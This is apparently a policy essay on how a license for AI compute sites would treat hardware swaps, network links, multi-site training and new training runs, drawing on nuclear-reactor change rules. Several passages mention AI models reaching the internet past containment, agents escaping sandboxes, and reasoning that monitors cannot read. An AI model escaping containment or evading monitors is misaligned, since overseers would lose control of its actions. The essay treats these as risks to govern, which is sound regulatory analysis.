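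The guidelines treat a new problem more strictly than the reactor rules do. If staff find something that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, they must immediately begin a plan to pause every run that depends on it. In 1997, NRC staff would normally have let a plant with degraded but working equipment keep running while the company applied for an amendment. The difference makes sense because a reactor's margins are known well enough to judge whether it can keep running in the meantime, and because pausing a training run costs money but does not interrupt anyone's electricity.

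For planned changes, the documents mostly combine a schedule with a few triggers. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developers' policies commonly include timelines for repeating evaluations and a process for updating the policy itself. Blockport reports that under OpenAI's framework for European and Californian law, the company reconsiders its report on a model at least every six months and revises it if further training changes what the model can do or if new integrations raise the risk. A regulator could borrow both triggers, but "raise the risk" has the same problem as "may be increased" had before 1999. It doesn't specify how large an increase counts, and nobody has yet spent years debating that threshold as the NRC and the nuclear industry did.

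A compute license would need to treat a model's crossing of a dangerous-capability threshold as a change in its own right, a trigger that reactors lack. A model can cross such a threshold partway through a run without any change to the hardware, and containment that was adequate may become inadequate within days. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach that level in cybersecurity.

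The license would also have to name one document as the baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for European and Californian law, depends on legal compute thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework does not, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI also says it will keep updating the Preparedness Framework. If an operator could freely rewrite its own baseline, it could delete a commitment and then make the change that the commitment had ruled out, much as some reactor owners once deleted descriptions from their safety analysis reports. The license would therefore have to make the operator apply the criteria to any revision of the baseline document.

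## Replacing accelerators and adding more

New chips can matter to a license because they can raise the cluster's peak throughput, which lets it finish larger training runs, or because they can disturb the controls that the safety analysis relies on. A rule that covered only one of these effects would miss some changes.

### The arithmetic of a swap

The time a training run takes depends on the hardware and on how well the job uses it:

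training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of peak throughput that a job sustains. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, sustains 4×10^18 FLOP/s at 40 percent utilization. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take this cluster 2.5×10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, peaks at about 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s, so 10,000 of them would finish the same run in about 116 days at the same utilization. In 289 days, they could complete a run 2.5 times as large.

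The B200 also draws more power, roughly 1,000 watts against 700, so an operator with no spare electricity could not replace its H100s one for one. Leaving aside cooling and the rest of the servers, its 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts, enough for 7,000 B200s. Those would have 1.75 times the peak throughput of the old cluster and would finish the run in 165 days. The 1,000-watt B200 is a little slower than the fastest version, at about 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s, which reduces the gain to about 1.6 times. In either case, the replacement would not exceed a license limit of 7 megawatts for the site.

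More generally, if a new chip is r times as fast as the old one and draws w times the power, replacing the old chips while keeping total power constant multiplies the cluster's throughput by r/w. Chip designers try to raise that ratio with every generation.

Megawatts are a good unit for a reactor's license limit because the heat in the core largely determines how bad an accident could be. The 3,020-megawatt limit at St. Lucie remains a useful measure of that hazard however many pumps the owner replaces. Megawatts are a less stable measure for a data center because the computation that each one can support keeps rising. Power is still worth recording, because an electricity meter is easy to read and its readings are hard to falsify. If an operator declares 5,000 H100s, which draw 3.5 megawatts, but its servers are using 10 megawatts, the inventory is probably incomplete.

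### Four kinds of hardware change

A license's safety analysis would cover an approved range of hardware, capacity, connections and workloads. For accelerators, a drafter could define this range by a ceiling on the site's total peak throughput and a list of the chip models whose firmware and security features the regulator has examined. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions.

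Suppose the regulator licenses the cluster of 10,000 H100s with a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s, exactly its peak. The table applies the formula to several changes the operator might make.

| Cluster after the change | Peak throughput (FLOP/s) | Power for the chips | Time for a 10^26 FLOP run | Above the ceiling? | New firmware and security features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, failed chips replaced with H100s | 10^19 | 7 MW | 289 days | No | Not if the firmware version matches |
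| 4,000 B200s | 10^19 | 4 MW | 289 days | No | Yes |
| 7,000 B200s | 1.75×10^19 | 7 MW | 165 days | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 B200s | 2.5×10^19 | 10 MW | 116 days | Yes | Yes |
| 15,000 H100s | 1.5×10^19 | 10.5 MW | 193 days | Yes | No |

*Assumes 10^15 FLOP/s and 700 watts for an H100, 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s and 1,000 watts for a B200, and 40 percent utilization.*

**Failed chips.** If 3 percent of the chips failed each year, the operator would replace nearly one a day, and a site with 100,000 chips would replace about eight. No regulator could approve each replacement individually. A compute license could exempt them as maintenance, as the reactor rule does. But a replacement H100 may arrive with newer firmware than the chip it replaces, and someone could tamper with it in transit. Before using the new chip, the operator would still need to load the approved firmware, enter the serial number in its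 inventory, and check that the stop system can reach the chip. An accelerator's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but a failed server's storage drives may contain copies of a model's weights, so the operator should not send them back to the manufacturer.

An operator might replace its 10,000 H100s with 4,000 B200s that provide the same throughput, purely to save electricity. If the old chips ran at full power all year, the swap would save about 26,000 megawatt-hours. The site would stay under its ceiling, so an engineer who looked only at throughput would screen the change out.

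The danger is that some settings depend on the old chip. A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, might enforce the cap on a run by counting chip-hours. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, a cap of 10^26 FLOP is 27.8 million chip-hours. If nobody updates the chip-hour limit when the B200s arrive, a job running at peak speed can perform 2.5×10^26 FLOP before the scheduler stops it. Engineers at Millstone Unit 2 missed a similar side effect, the delay in hydrogen monitoring.

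The new chips would also need new drivers, report their activity in a different form and use a different method to prove that their firmware is genuine. Any of these changes could break the workload records or weaken the protection of the weights. An accelerator also has far more properties to compare than the bolts on a rupture disk, and San Onofre's replacement steam generators did the same job as the originals but failed in a new way. The regulator could reduce repeated work by examining each chip model once and letting every licensee rely on the result, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft designs. Each operator would still have to check its own scheduler.

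Whether the two clusters have the same throughput depends on the arithmetic used. The figures above are for 16-bit arithmetic, but chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. The H100 is fastest in 8-bit arithmetic, at about 2×10^15 FLOP/s, while the B200 has a 4-bit mode, which the H100 lacks, that reaches about 10^16 FLOP/s. So the 4,000 B200s match the old cluster in 16-bit arithmetic but can perform twice as many operations per second if each cluster uses its fastest mode. This doesn't mean they can train a model twice as large, because an operation on shorter numbers accomplishes less. But the license has to specify which arithmetic the ceiling refers to, or operators and inspectors will reach different answers.

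**A new generation that raises throughput.** With 7,000 or 10,000 B200s the site exceeds its ceiling, and under a criterion like the reactor rule's (vii) the operator would need prior approval. Faster chips also affect the controls. If the license allows 30 minutes from an alert to a halt, the stop system may still meet that limit after the swap, but an AI agent running on chips that generate text 2.5 times as fast could do in those 30 minutes what used to take it 75. Monitoring software would have to read 2.5 times as much output, and it would fall behind if the operator upgraded the machines that run the models but not those that run the monitors.

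An operator might offer to install 10,000 B200s and use software to limit them to 40 percent of their full speed, which would keep the site at 10^19 FLOP/s. As with the valve that would have lost its lock, the limit would depend on procedure, and someone could lift it in minutes without new hardware or electrical work. A compute license should probably count the chips at full speed, regardless of any software limit.

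Adding 5,000 more H100s raises the site's throughput by half with hardware the regulator already knows. The firmware and security features are the same, so the remaining question about the controls is whether, at the larger size, the stop system can still halt every chip within its time limit and the logging system can keep up. The network fabric determines whether the new racks can work on the same job as the old ones. If they can't, the site's total throughput rises but its largest possible run does not.

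An operator that expects to grow could ask for a higher ceiling at the start, much like the plant that analyzed a steam line break at 105 percent power. But nobody can time a stop on 15,000 chips when only 10,000 are in the building. The NRC mostly did not have this difficulty, because a calculation can cover a power level that the plant has not reached. The license could allow the higher ceiling and require a test result at each stage before the new racks take on work. It would also need a way to handle a string of small additions, since each might look trivial alone.

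### What current rules count as a change

Singapore's Parliament passed a licensing law for data centers on October 7, 2026, with support from all its members (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The law creates two licenses. One covers the security and resilience of large cloud services and of data centers of at least 10 megawatts that serve outside customers. The other covers energy efficiency and other environmental matters and starts at 3 megawatts.

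The 10 megawatts refer to "critical IT load", which the Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) defines as the most electrical power that the data center's design can supply to its computing and network equipment. Because the load depends on the design, an operator does not change it by filling a half-empty hall with new racks or by swapping 10,000 H100s for 7,000 B200s. The 3-megawatt license must state the load at which the data center may operate, so an operator that built more power capacity and wanted to use it would presumably have to get the license changed first. The regulator can modify license conditions when a licensee applies, or on its own initiative after giving at least 28 days for written objections.

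The bill requires a licensee to report within seven days of learning that someone has acquired 5 percent of its shares or votes. It sets no comparable deadline for reporting a new generation of chips. The government has yet to write many of the detailed rules, in regulations and codes of practice, and could add such a deadline there.

Another clause might even encourage swaps. It lets the government set efficiency requirements for the computing equipment inside a data center, whether the operator or a customer installed it. Newer chips usually do more work per watt, so an operator facing a stricter standard might replace its chips and, if it kept using all its power, end up with far more throughput. The clause also shows a problem that any compute license would have. Many data centers rent space to customers who own their servers, and such a customer could replace every accelerator in its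 racks without any action by the licensee.

The law was written for other risks. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, cites outages such as a cooling failure in October 2023 that caused 2.5 million failed payments and cash machine transactions. Power is a sensible measure for that purpose, since a bigger facility generally serves more people. The 10-megawatt license does not apply to data centers that a company uses solely for internal purposes, so a developer that trained models only for itself in its own building might need just the environmental license.

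US export rules come closer to treating a chip swap as a change. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can approve a data center abroad in advance to receive controlled chips. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, a regulation from October 2024, requires the approved company to promptly report any "material or substantive change" relating to the approval, but does not define the phrase. The application lists the items the company wants by export classification number. The H100 and B200 fall under the same number, so swapping one for the other might not depart from the list. But BIS also considers the applicant's technology roadmap and its ability to prevent misuse of its computing power, so an upgrade two years ahead of the roadmap might well count as a material change.

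Even if the company did not report the swap as a change, BIS would learn of it from the company's twice-yearly reports. Each report must include an inventory of the controlled items the company has received, with dates, a description of how it is using its computing power, and a list of its customers and what they do with theirs. A swap finished in early January would appear in the report due on July 15, whereas the NRC may wait two years for a summary of a change at a reactor.

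The export rule also covers chips after an operator removes them. The company may use them only at its own facility in an approved destination, and it may move them within the country only to another of its own approved locations. A domestic compute license would need a similar provision. Ten thousand retired H100s still have a combined peak of 10^19 FLOP/s, and if the license covered only one building, an operator could comply there while using the old chips to equip a second site.

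In November 2026 BIS amended its export regulations, including the part that contains the approval scheme, and introduced a limit based on throughput. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips that they know will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, other countries under US arms embargoes, or Macau. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12,000,000. This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, which removes most of the ambiguity about 4-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 scores about 16,000 and a B200 about 40,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s or 300 B200s.

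Suppose a data center rents 500 H100s to a company with a Chinese parent. Their computing power totals 8 million, under the threshold. If the data center replaces them with 500 B200s, the total rises to 20 million, and whoever ships the new chips needs a license. The chips' power use rises from 0.35 to 0.5 megawatts, too little to matter for either of Singapore's licenses. The rule also applies to later changes of use, such as when a data center with no such customers takes one on above the threshold after its chips have arrived. Data centers that already provided that much computing power to these companies have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license.

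Of these measures, only the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop upgrades outright. Its official title refers to the construction of new data centers, but its main provision also bars the "upgrading" of existing ones until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers on their neighbors. The bill does not define "upgrading", but it defines an AI data center to include equipment "such as server racks", so replacing the equipment inside looks like upgrading the data center, even if the building stays the same.

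On that reading, the bill would block the move from 10,000 H100s to 4,000 B200s, even though the move cuts the power for the chips by more than 40 percent and two of the bill's aims are to protect consumers' electricity bills and the climate. Replacing a failed chip with the same model sounds more like repair, and a court would probably allow it. Other cases fall in between, such as when an H100 fails and the operator can only find a newer chip to replace it.

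Small sites could be covered too. A facility counts if it exceeds 20 megawatts and has either high-power racks or liquid cooling. It also counts, at any size, if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". Once the moratorium ended, the laws that replaced it would have to let affected communities approve or reject each construction or upgrade. If "upgrading" were still undefined, a town might end up voting on a delivery of chips, and the term would cause the same kind of dispute as "may be increased", with many more parties.

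The U.S. Senate bill would also have the Department of Energy publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, covering water, energy, noise, wages and other topics, but not the number or type of its chips. The Senate sent the bill to the commerce committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

### What hardware shows about use

Operators can reasonably object that if approval depends on hardware, the regulator will spend its time on harmless hardware changes. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators might train a frontier model, but it might equally recommend videos, forecast the weather or answer customers' questions for a bank. An operator that upgrades to serve the same bank more cheaply has not made anyone less safe. Another could take on a dangerous job with no new hardware, just by running its old chips for longer.

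BIS has conceded part of this. According to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, the new license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because they do not pose the same threat to national security. These systems may use chips identical to those that train frontier models. Under the approval scheme for data centers abroad, each company is also asked who its customers are and what they are computing, which a chip inventory does not show.

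But a regulator can tell from the hardware what an operator cannot do. At their 16-bit peak, with no interruptions, 10,000 H100s would take more than three years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. A regulator that knows the inventory can rule out such a run at that site this year without reading the logs. With 10,000 B200s, the run would take about 15 months at peak, and the regulator would have to start relying on the logs and the scheduler. So a swap can matter even if the operator's intentions have not changed.

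A harmless change can also need approval, as under 50.59. A bank's chatbot may be safe running on B200s, but if the regulator's analysis assumed H100s, its stop times, chip-hour limits and firmware checks were based on hardware the operator has since replaced.

The objection is much stronger against a rule that relied on throughput alone. Peak throughput doesn't show whether thieves could copy the weights or whether an agent could reach the internet, and a modest cluster can run a dangerous model trained elsewhere. If algorithms improve, a ceiling that once ruled out the most capable models will no longer do so. An operator facing months of review might also keep its old chips, which use more electricity, much as some utilities dropped beneficial changes before 1999.

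The threshold in the November rule depends on both the throughput of the chips and who is using them, so an operator can pass it by changing either. A domestic license could use the same structure. An operator whose scheduler refuses any job above the cap, and whose logs account for nearly all of its accelerator time, could have a ceiling well above its current hardware and upgrade freely up to that ceiling. An operator that rents out whole racks and cannot say what its customers run would have a ceiling close to what it has already installed.

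## New network fabric and links between sites

An operator can enable larger training runs at its data center without adding accelerators. The formula for training time includes every chip working on a job, and the network determines how many chips can work together. If a site's accelerators are in groups too poorly connected to share a job, new switches or a changed setting may connect them well enough to do so.

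Chips that train one model share updates to its weights several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Adding more chips may not speed up training if the links between them are slow.

### Links in a rack, a building and a region

Engineers sort these links by distance into three layers, called scale-up, scale-out and scale-across. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* traces these terms in part to Nvidia's chief executive. Scale-up links join the chips in a rack. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks from the B200 generation, each chip can send the others 7.2 terabits per second. Scale-out links join the racks in a building, and each carries 200 to 400 gigabits per second, according to Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training*. The newest equipment reaches 800 gigabits per second.

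Scale-across links join separate buildings or distant sites. Juniper's *Training over 50km 800GE links with PTX routers* (2025) describes a test of training between two sites at up to 800 gigabits per second in each direction. DriveNets, another supplier, reports that its customer WhiteFiber runs two data centers 83 km apart as one cluster. Nvidia also sells such equipment, and its *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* argues that the network has to "stop being a site boundary", but a license for a single site depends on that boundary.

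Suppose two sites each hold a copy of a model with a trillion parameters (weights) and must exchange an update for every parameter. At 16 bits per parameter, the update is 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link carries it in 160 seconds, and an 800-gigabit-per-second link carries it in 20 seconds.

The sites would have to repeat this exchange many times. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 updates. If the chips waited during every exchange, that would add 435 days to a run over the slower link and 54 days over the faster one. Operators therefore bundle links, and sixteen 800-gigabit links would cut the wait to about three and a half days.

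With enough bandwidth, distance slows training only slightly. Nvidia split the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers about 1,000 km apart and reached over 96 percent of single-site speed. The test used only 3,072 chips, and Nvidia sells the software involved, but the result gives regulators no reason to rely on distance to keep two sites from working together.

### Training that rarely synchronizes

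Operators can also do without fast links by exchanging updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in November 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps on different data. The sites then average the changes in their weights since the last exchange, apply the result to the shared model and start again from there. Exchanging every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. Epoch AI reports that the researchers went that far with only a small loss of performance.

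The table shows the effect on the trillion-parameter example.

| Connection | Speed | One 2-terabyte exchange | Total wait, exchanging every step | Total wait, exchanging every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip within a rack | 7.2 Tbit/s | 2 seconds | 6 days | 17 minutes |
| Dedicated link between sites | 800 Gbit/s | 20 seconds | 54 days | 2.6 hours |
| Dedicated link between sites | 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 435 days | 21 hours |
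| Ordinary connection between data centers | 5 Gbit/s | 53 minutes | 24 years | 17 days |
| Upload over a business internet line | 110 Mbit/s | 40 hours | 1,100 years | 2.2 years |

*Assumes 235,000 steps, one link, no compression, and chips that wait during each exchange.*

The copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss as the method's main limitation. Drawing on a study of how DiLoCo scales, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight cuts effective training compute 1.5-fold, and that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data center. A company with two or three large sites would need much less extra compute.

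Google DeepMind has since reduced the waiting as well. Its *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the weights into 24 parts and sends one part at each step while the chips keep computing. In a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model spread over eight data centers, keeping the chips busy 95 percent of the time required 198 gigabits per second with conventional training and 0.84 with the new method, which compressed its updates to 4 bits per number. In tests with up to 9 billion parameters, models trained with the new method scored about as well as conventionally trained ones.

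*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports a training run outside simulation. The run trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional training. The paper calls the speed comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved the extra bandwidth that a serious conventional run would get. The more important result for a regulator is that the run used roughly the capacity that already exists between data centers.

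### How large these runs have become

Training a model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. By this estimate, INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, took 6×10^22 FLOP. Nous Research's Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens in 2025, took about 3×10^23 FLOP.

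*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 5×10^23 FLOP. Anyone with eight B200s could join, and up to 20 participants contributed at a time. Each trained alone for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. The updates were compressed more than 146-fold, and uploads were limited to 110 megabits per second. The model scored about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. According to BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the network that trained the model planned a far larger one next.

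Other projects give each participant only a slice of the model. In *Orion-100B* (Cruz), the company Macrocosmos reports training a 100-billion-parameter model in 16 slices on 48 older Nvidia chips in five US data centers. The run reached about 65 percent of the speed of chips in one building. But it lasted two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, so it shows that the system works but is weak evidence about the quality of a finished model. *Agora* (2026) describes a 40-day run that trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, with 330 contributors who mostly used consumer graphics cards.

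All of these used far less than 10^26 FLOP, and Covenant-72B used about a 200th of that. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralized runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts that volunteers will gather enough chips this decade.

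*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by a company that already owns several large sites from training that depends on volunteers. The corporate case matters more for a license. According to Lockwood, Google has trained Gemini across multiple sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, although it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

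### New switches in one hall

Suppose a licensed hall holds 10,000 H100s on 400-gigabit links, and the operator replaces the switches and network cards to reach 800 gigabits. If each training step took 3 seconds of computing and 1 second of waiting on the network, it now takes 3.5 seconds, and the hall completes 14 percent more steps in a year. If the licensed capacity was calculated with every chip running at its peak and no waiting, the site stays within its approved range, and this part of the change would screen out.

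New switches often have more ports too. Suppose the old ones joined the chips in four blocks of 2,500, with only low-bandwidth links between blocks. At peak performance, one block needs 463 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, while the whole hall needs 116 days. If the safety analysis relied on the separation between blocks to rule out such a run within a year, an upgrade that uses the extra ports to join them invalidates the analysis, and the operator should need prior approval.

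The switches may also perform one of the license's design functions, such as stopping jobs by cutting network access or limiting outbound traffic. Before any customer's job runs on the new equipment, the operator would have to repeat the stop test and check that the old traffic limits still apply.

### A partition between customers

An operator that rents 5,000 chips to each of two customers may separate them only by switch settings. If one customer leaves and the other wants the whole hall, an engineer can remove the partition in minutes without changing the chip inventory.

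Reactor engineers would recognize this as a cross-tie, a connection between trains of equipment that a plant's analysis treated as independent. Under the February 2000 draft of the Nuclear Energy Institute's guide, if the analysis considered failures one train at a time because the trains were independent, engineers who propose a cross-tie have to look again at whether a malfunction has become more likely (criterion ii) and whether it could have new results (criterion vi). A loss of independence always needs prior approval, so a cross-tie that leaves the trains permanently joined would need it, but one that operators can reliably isolate might not.

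The comparison works for failures a partition prevents. With the partition gone, an agent that escapes one customer's sandbox may reach the other customer's weights. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, a shared package service connected tasks that its engineers had treated as isolated.

A compute partition can also limit the size of a run, a function with no equivalent in a reactor. Joining two cooling trains does not make the reactor more powerful, but joining two halves of a cluster doubles the largest possible run. A compute rule would need to cover both functions of a partition. If the departing customer has wiped its drives and the scheduler enforces the cap on each run regardless of the partition, the operator could reasonably proceed on its own evaluation. If the partition alone kept runs under the cap, the operator would need approval.

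### A link between two licensed sites

Suppose an operator has two licensed sites with 10,000 H100s each, and each license caps a run at 10^26 FLOP. The operator leases fiber between them and trains one model on both. Each site's scheduler records a job of 9×10^25 FLOP and allows it, but the full run uses 1.8×10^26 FLOP.

Engineers at either site could miss a problem if they checked only their own site's safety analysis, because their chips and scheduler would be unchanged and the only addition would be a cable. A compute license would therefore have to count each model's training compute across all sites and treat a new link between compute sites as a change at both.

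Linking sites also makes a run harder to stop. Google DeepMind designed its method so that training continues when a whole group of chips fails, and a group that comes back online can copy the model's current state from another. If a regulator ordered one site to halt, the run could therefore continue at the other. The safety analysis for a linked pair would need to include a stop system that reaches both sites and a test that halts them together.

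Requiring approval for new dedicated links would still miss an operator that uses its existing internet connection. A limit on outbound traffic, which a license might include to prevent the theft of weights, would catch some of these runs. At 10 megabits per second, sending the trillion-parameter update once takes 18 days. Covenant-72B's compression cuts that to about six hours, but a run of 235,000 steps with an exchange every 30 steps would still need more than five years. If compression that strong also worked with an exchange every 500 steps, which nobody has shown at this size, the total would be about four months. An operator should therefore also have to declare any job that spans sites, under a clause like the reactor rule's on tests and experiments.

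### Definitions that use network speed

The best-known legal definition of an AI cluster relied on link speed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, since revoked, required companies to report large clusters to the government. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered machines in a single data center that were connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, the capacity of about 100,000 H100s.

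The location and the speed made sense for the training methods of the time. A hundred thousand chips on slow links could not jointly train one model, so there was little reason to count them together. The first DiLoCo paper appeared about two weeks after the order.

The order's test would not have covered two sites with 60,000 H100s each, because each site peaks at 6×10^19 operations per second. Joining them with a bundle of 800-gigabit links would not have changed that, since the machines were not in one data center. This gap existed even for conventional training. Low-communication training methods also weaken the speed condition, because a company could split one building into two clusters joined by 50-gigabit links and still train a single model on both.

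Lowering the speed threshold would not fix this. If each step takes 10 seconds, sending a trillion-parameter update every 500 steps requires an average of 3.2 gigabits per second. With Covenant-72B's compression, it would require about 44 megabits per second, less than the 60 that Epoch AI gives as a typical home upload speed. If the threshold were low enough to cover that connection, almost any two computers on the internet would count as one cluster.

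The government could instead add up all the chips a company controls and ignore the links. That would cover the two sites with 60,000 H100s, but also a cloud company with 100 sites of 1,000 chips that never work together. The total is better suited to deciding who must keep records and declare runs that span sites. Inside a building, an engineer can still use link speed to work out how many chips a conventional job could run on after a change of switches.

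## New training runs

A regulator can use an operator's chips and network links to work out how large a training run could be, but not to tell when a new kind of run begins. For example, a developer can let a model search the web during training without changing the cluster's hardware.

At reactors, the clause on tests and experiments covers the use of unchanged equipment outside the bounds of the safety analysis. Whether a similar clause would cover a training run depends on how the operator's analysis describes normal operation. If the description is only that the site trains AI models, every run is normal operation. But if the analysis lists past runs one by one, every new run is an experiment that the operator would have to evaluate.

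Refueling offers a better pattern for licensing training runs. Every 18 to 24 months a reactor gets a slightly different core, and the company checks it against the safety analysis. Since 1988 the NRC has let companies move the limits that vary from core to core out of the technical specifications and into a separate report, as long as they calculate those limits by approved methods. A routine reload therefore needs no license amendment, though a new type of fuel may. A compute license could likewise describe a family of training runs and let the operator host any run within it.

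### Size, method and access

Suppose the largest model trained at a site took 5×10^25 FLOP, the developer tested it for dangerous capabilities, and the regulator accepted the results. The safety analysis has evidence up to that size and has to extrapolate beyond it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists as a limitation that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". A drafter could therefore set the license's cap on a run at a multiple of the compute used to train the largest evaluated model. With a multiple of two, the cap here would be 10^26 FLOP, and it would rise as larger models were evaluated.

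A new training method matters if it breaks an assumption that one of the site's controls relies on. For example, software that monitors a model's reasoning in plain words would no longer work if the developer trained the model to reason in internal numbers instead. A small reinforcement learning run can also strain containment more than a large pretraining run, because the model may run code and call tools during reinforcement learning, whereas in pretraining it only learns to predict text and cannot act on anything.

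Access to tools and networks needs its own test. OpenAI's models reached the internet in July and September 2026 through a package service and DNS, and neither route depended on how much compute they used.

| Proposed run | Model's total training compute (FLOP) | What is new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same recipe, newer data | 4×10^25 | Nothing | Ordinary operation |
| Adapting a finished model to a bank's documents | 4×10^25, of which 10^23 is new | Nothing | Ordinary operation |
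| Larger pretraining run | 8×10^25 | Size, within the cap | Written evaluation |
| Much larger pretraining run | 2×10^26 | Size, above the cap | Prior approval |
| Reinforcement learning with live web search | 4.5×10^25 | Network access | Prior approval |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning that monitors cannot read | 4.5×10^25 | Method | Written evaluation, and approval unless another control replaces the monitor |

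*Assumes a largest evaluated model of 5×10^25 FLOP, a cap of 10^26, and a safety analysis in which models train offline and software reads their reasoning.*

The FLOP total has to carry over between training jobs on the same model. Otherwise a developer could train to 9×10^25 FLOP, stop, and count the next 9×10^25 as a new run.

### What a compute cap misses

Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same compute. Anthropic has sometimes called such improvements "compute multipliers", according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, treats a model's overall capability as a product:

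effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

If a developer's methods become three times as efficient, a run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model that would previously have needed 3×10^26 FLOP. The scheduler still counts 10^26 FLOP, so it lets the job finish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence of how fast this is happening at one company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on released and unreleased models. They relied on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*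 (2026). METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

A regulator who watched only training compute would therefore have noticed nothing unusual in a year when the pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled. If compute and algorithms had each supplied half of the earlier growth, and compute kept its old pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times. If efficiency used to triple every year, roughly what Epoch AI has estimated for language models, three times that pace would mean a 27-fold gain in a year. A model that needed 2.7×10^27 FLOP one year could then be trained under a cap of 10^26 FLOP the next.

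The evidence is too uncertain to put that figure in a regulation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

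The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reads the same trend differently. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's speed-up looks similar but came about a year later, so it may be the same one-time gain and owe little to AI doing research. If so, a change of method caused the speed-up, and a count of total compute would not reveal that.

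Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives more weight to the compute researchers use for experiments. The paper uses a borrowed model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. Doubling progress through labor alone would take about 3.5 times as much labor, but if experiment compute also doubled, twice as much labor would be enough. After accounting for growth in experiment compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI and favors rules that restrict such compute. A cap on compute per run would not restrict it, because a developer can spread experiments over thousands of small jobs.

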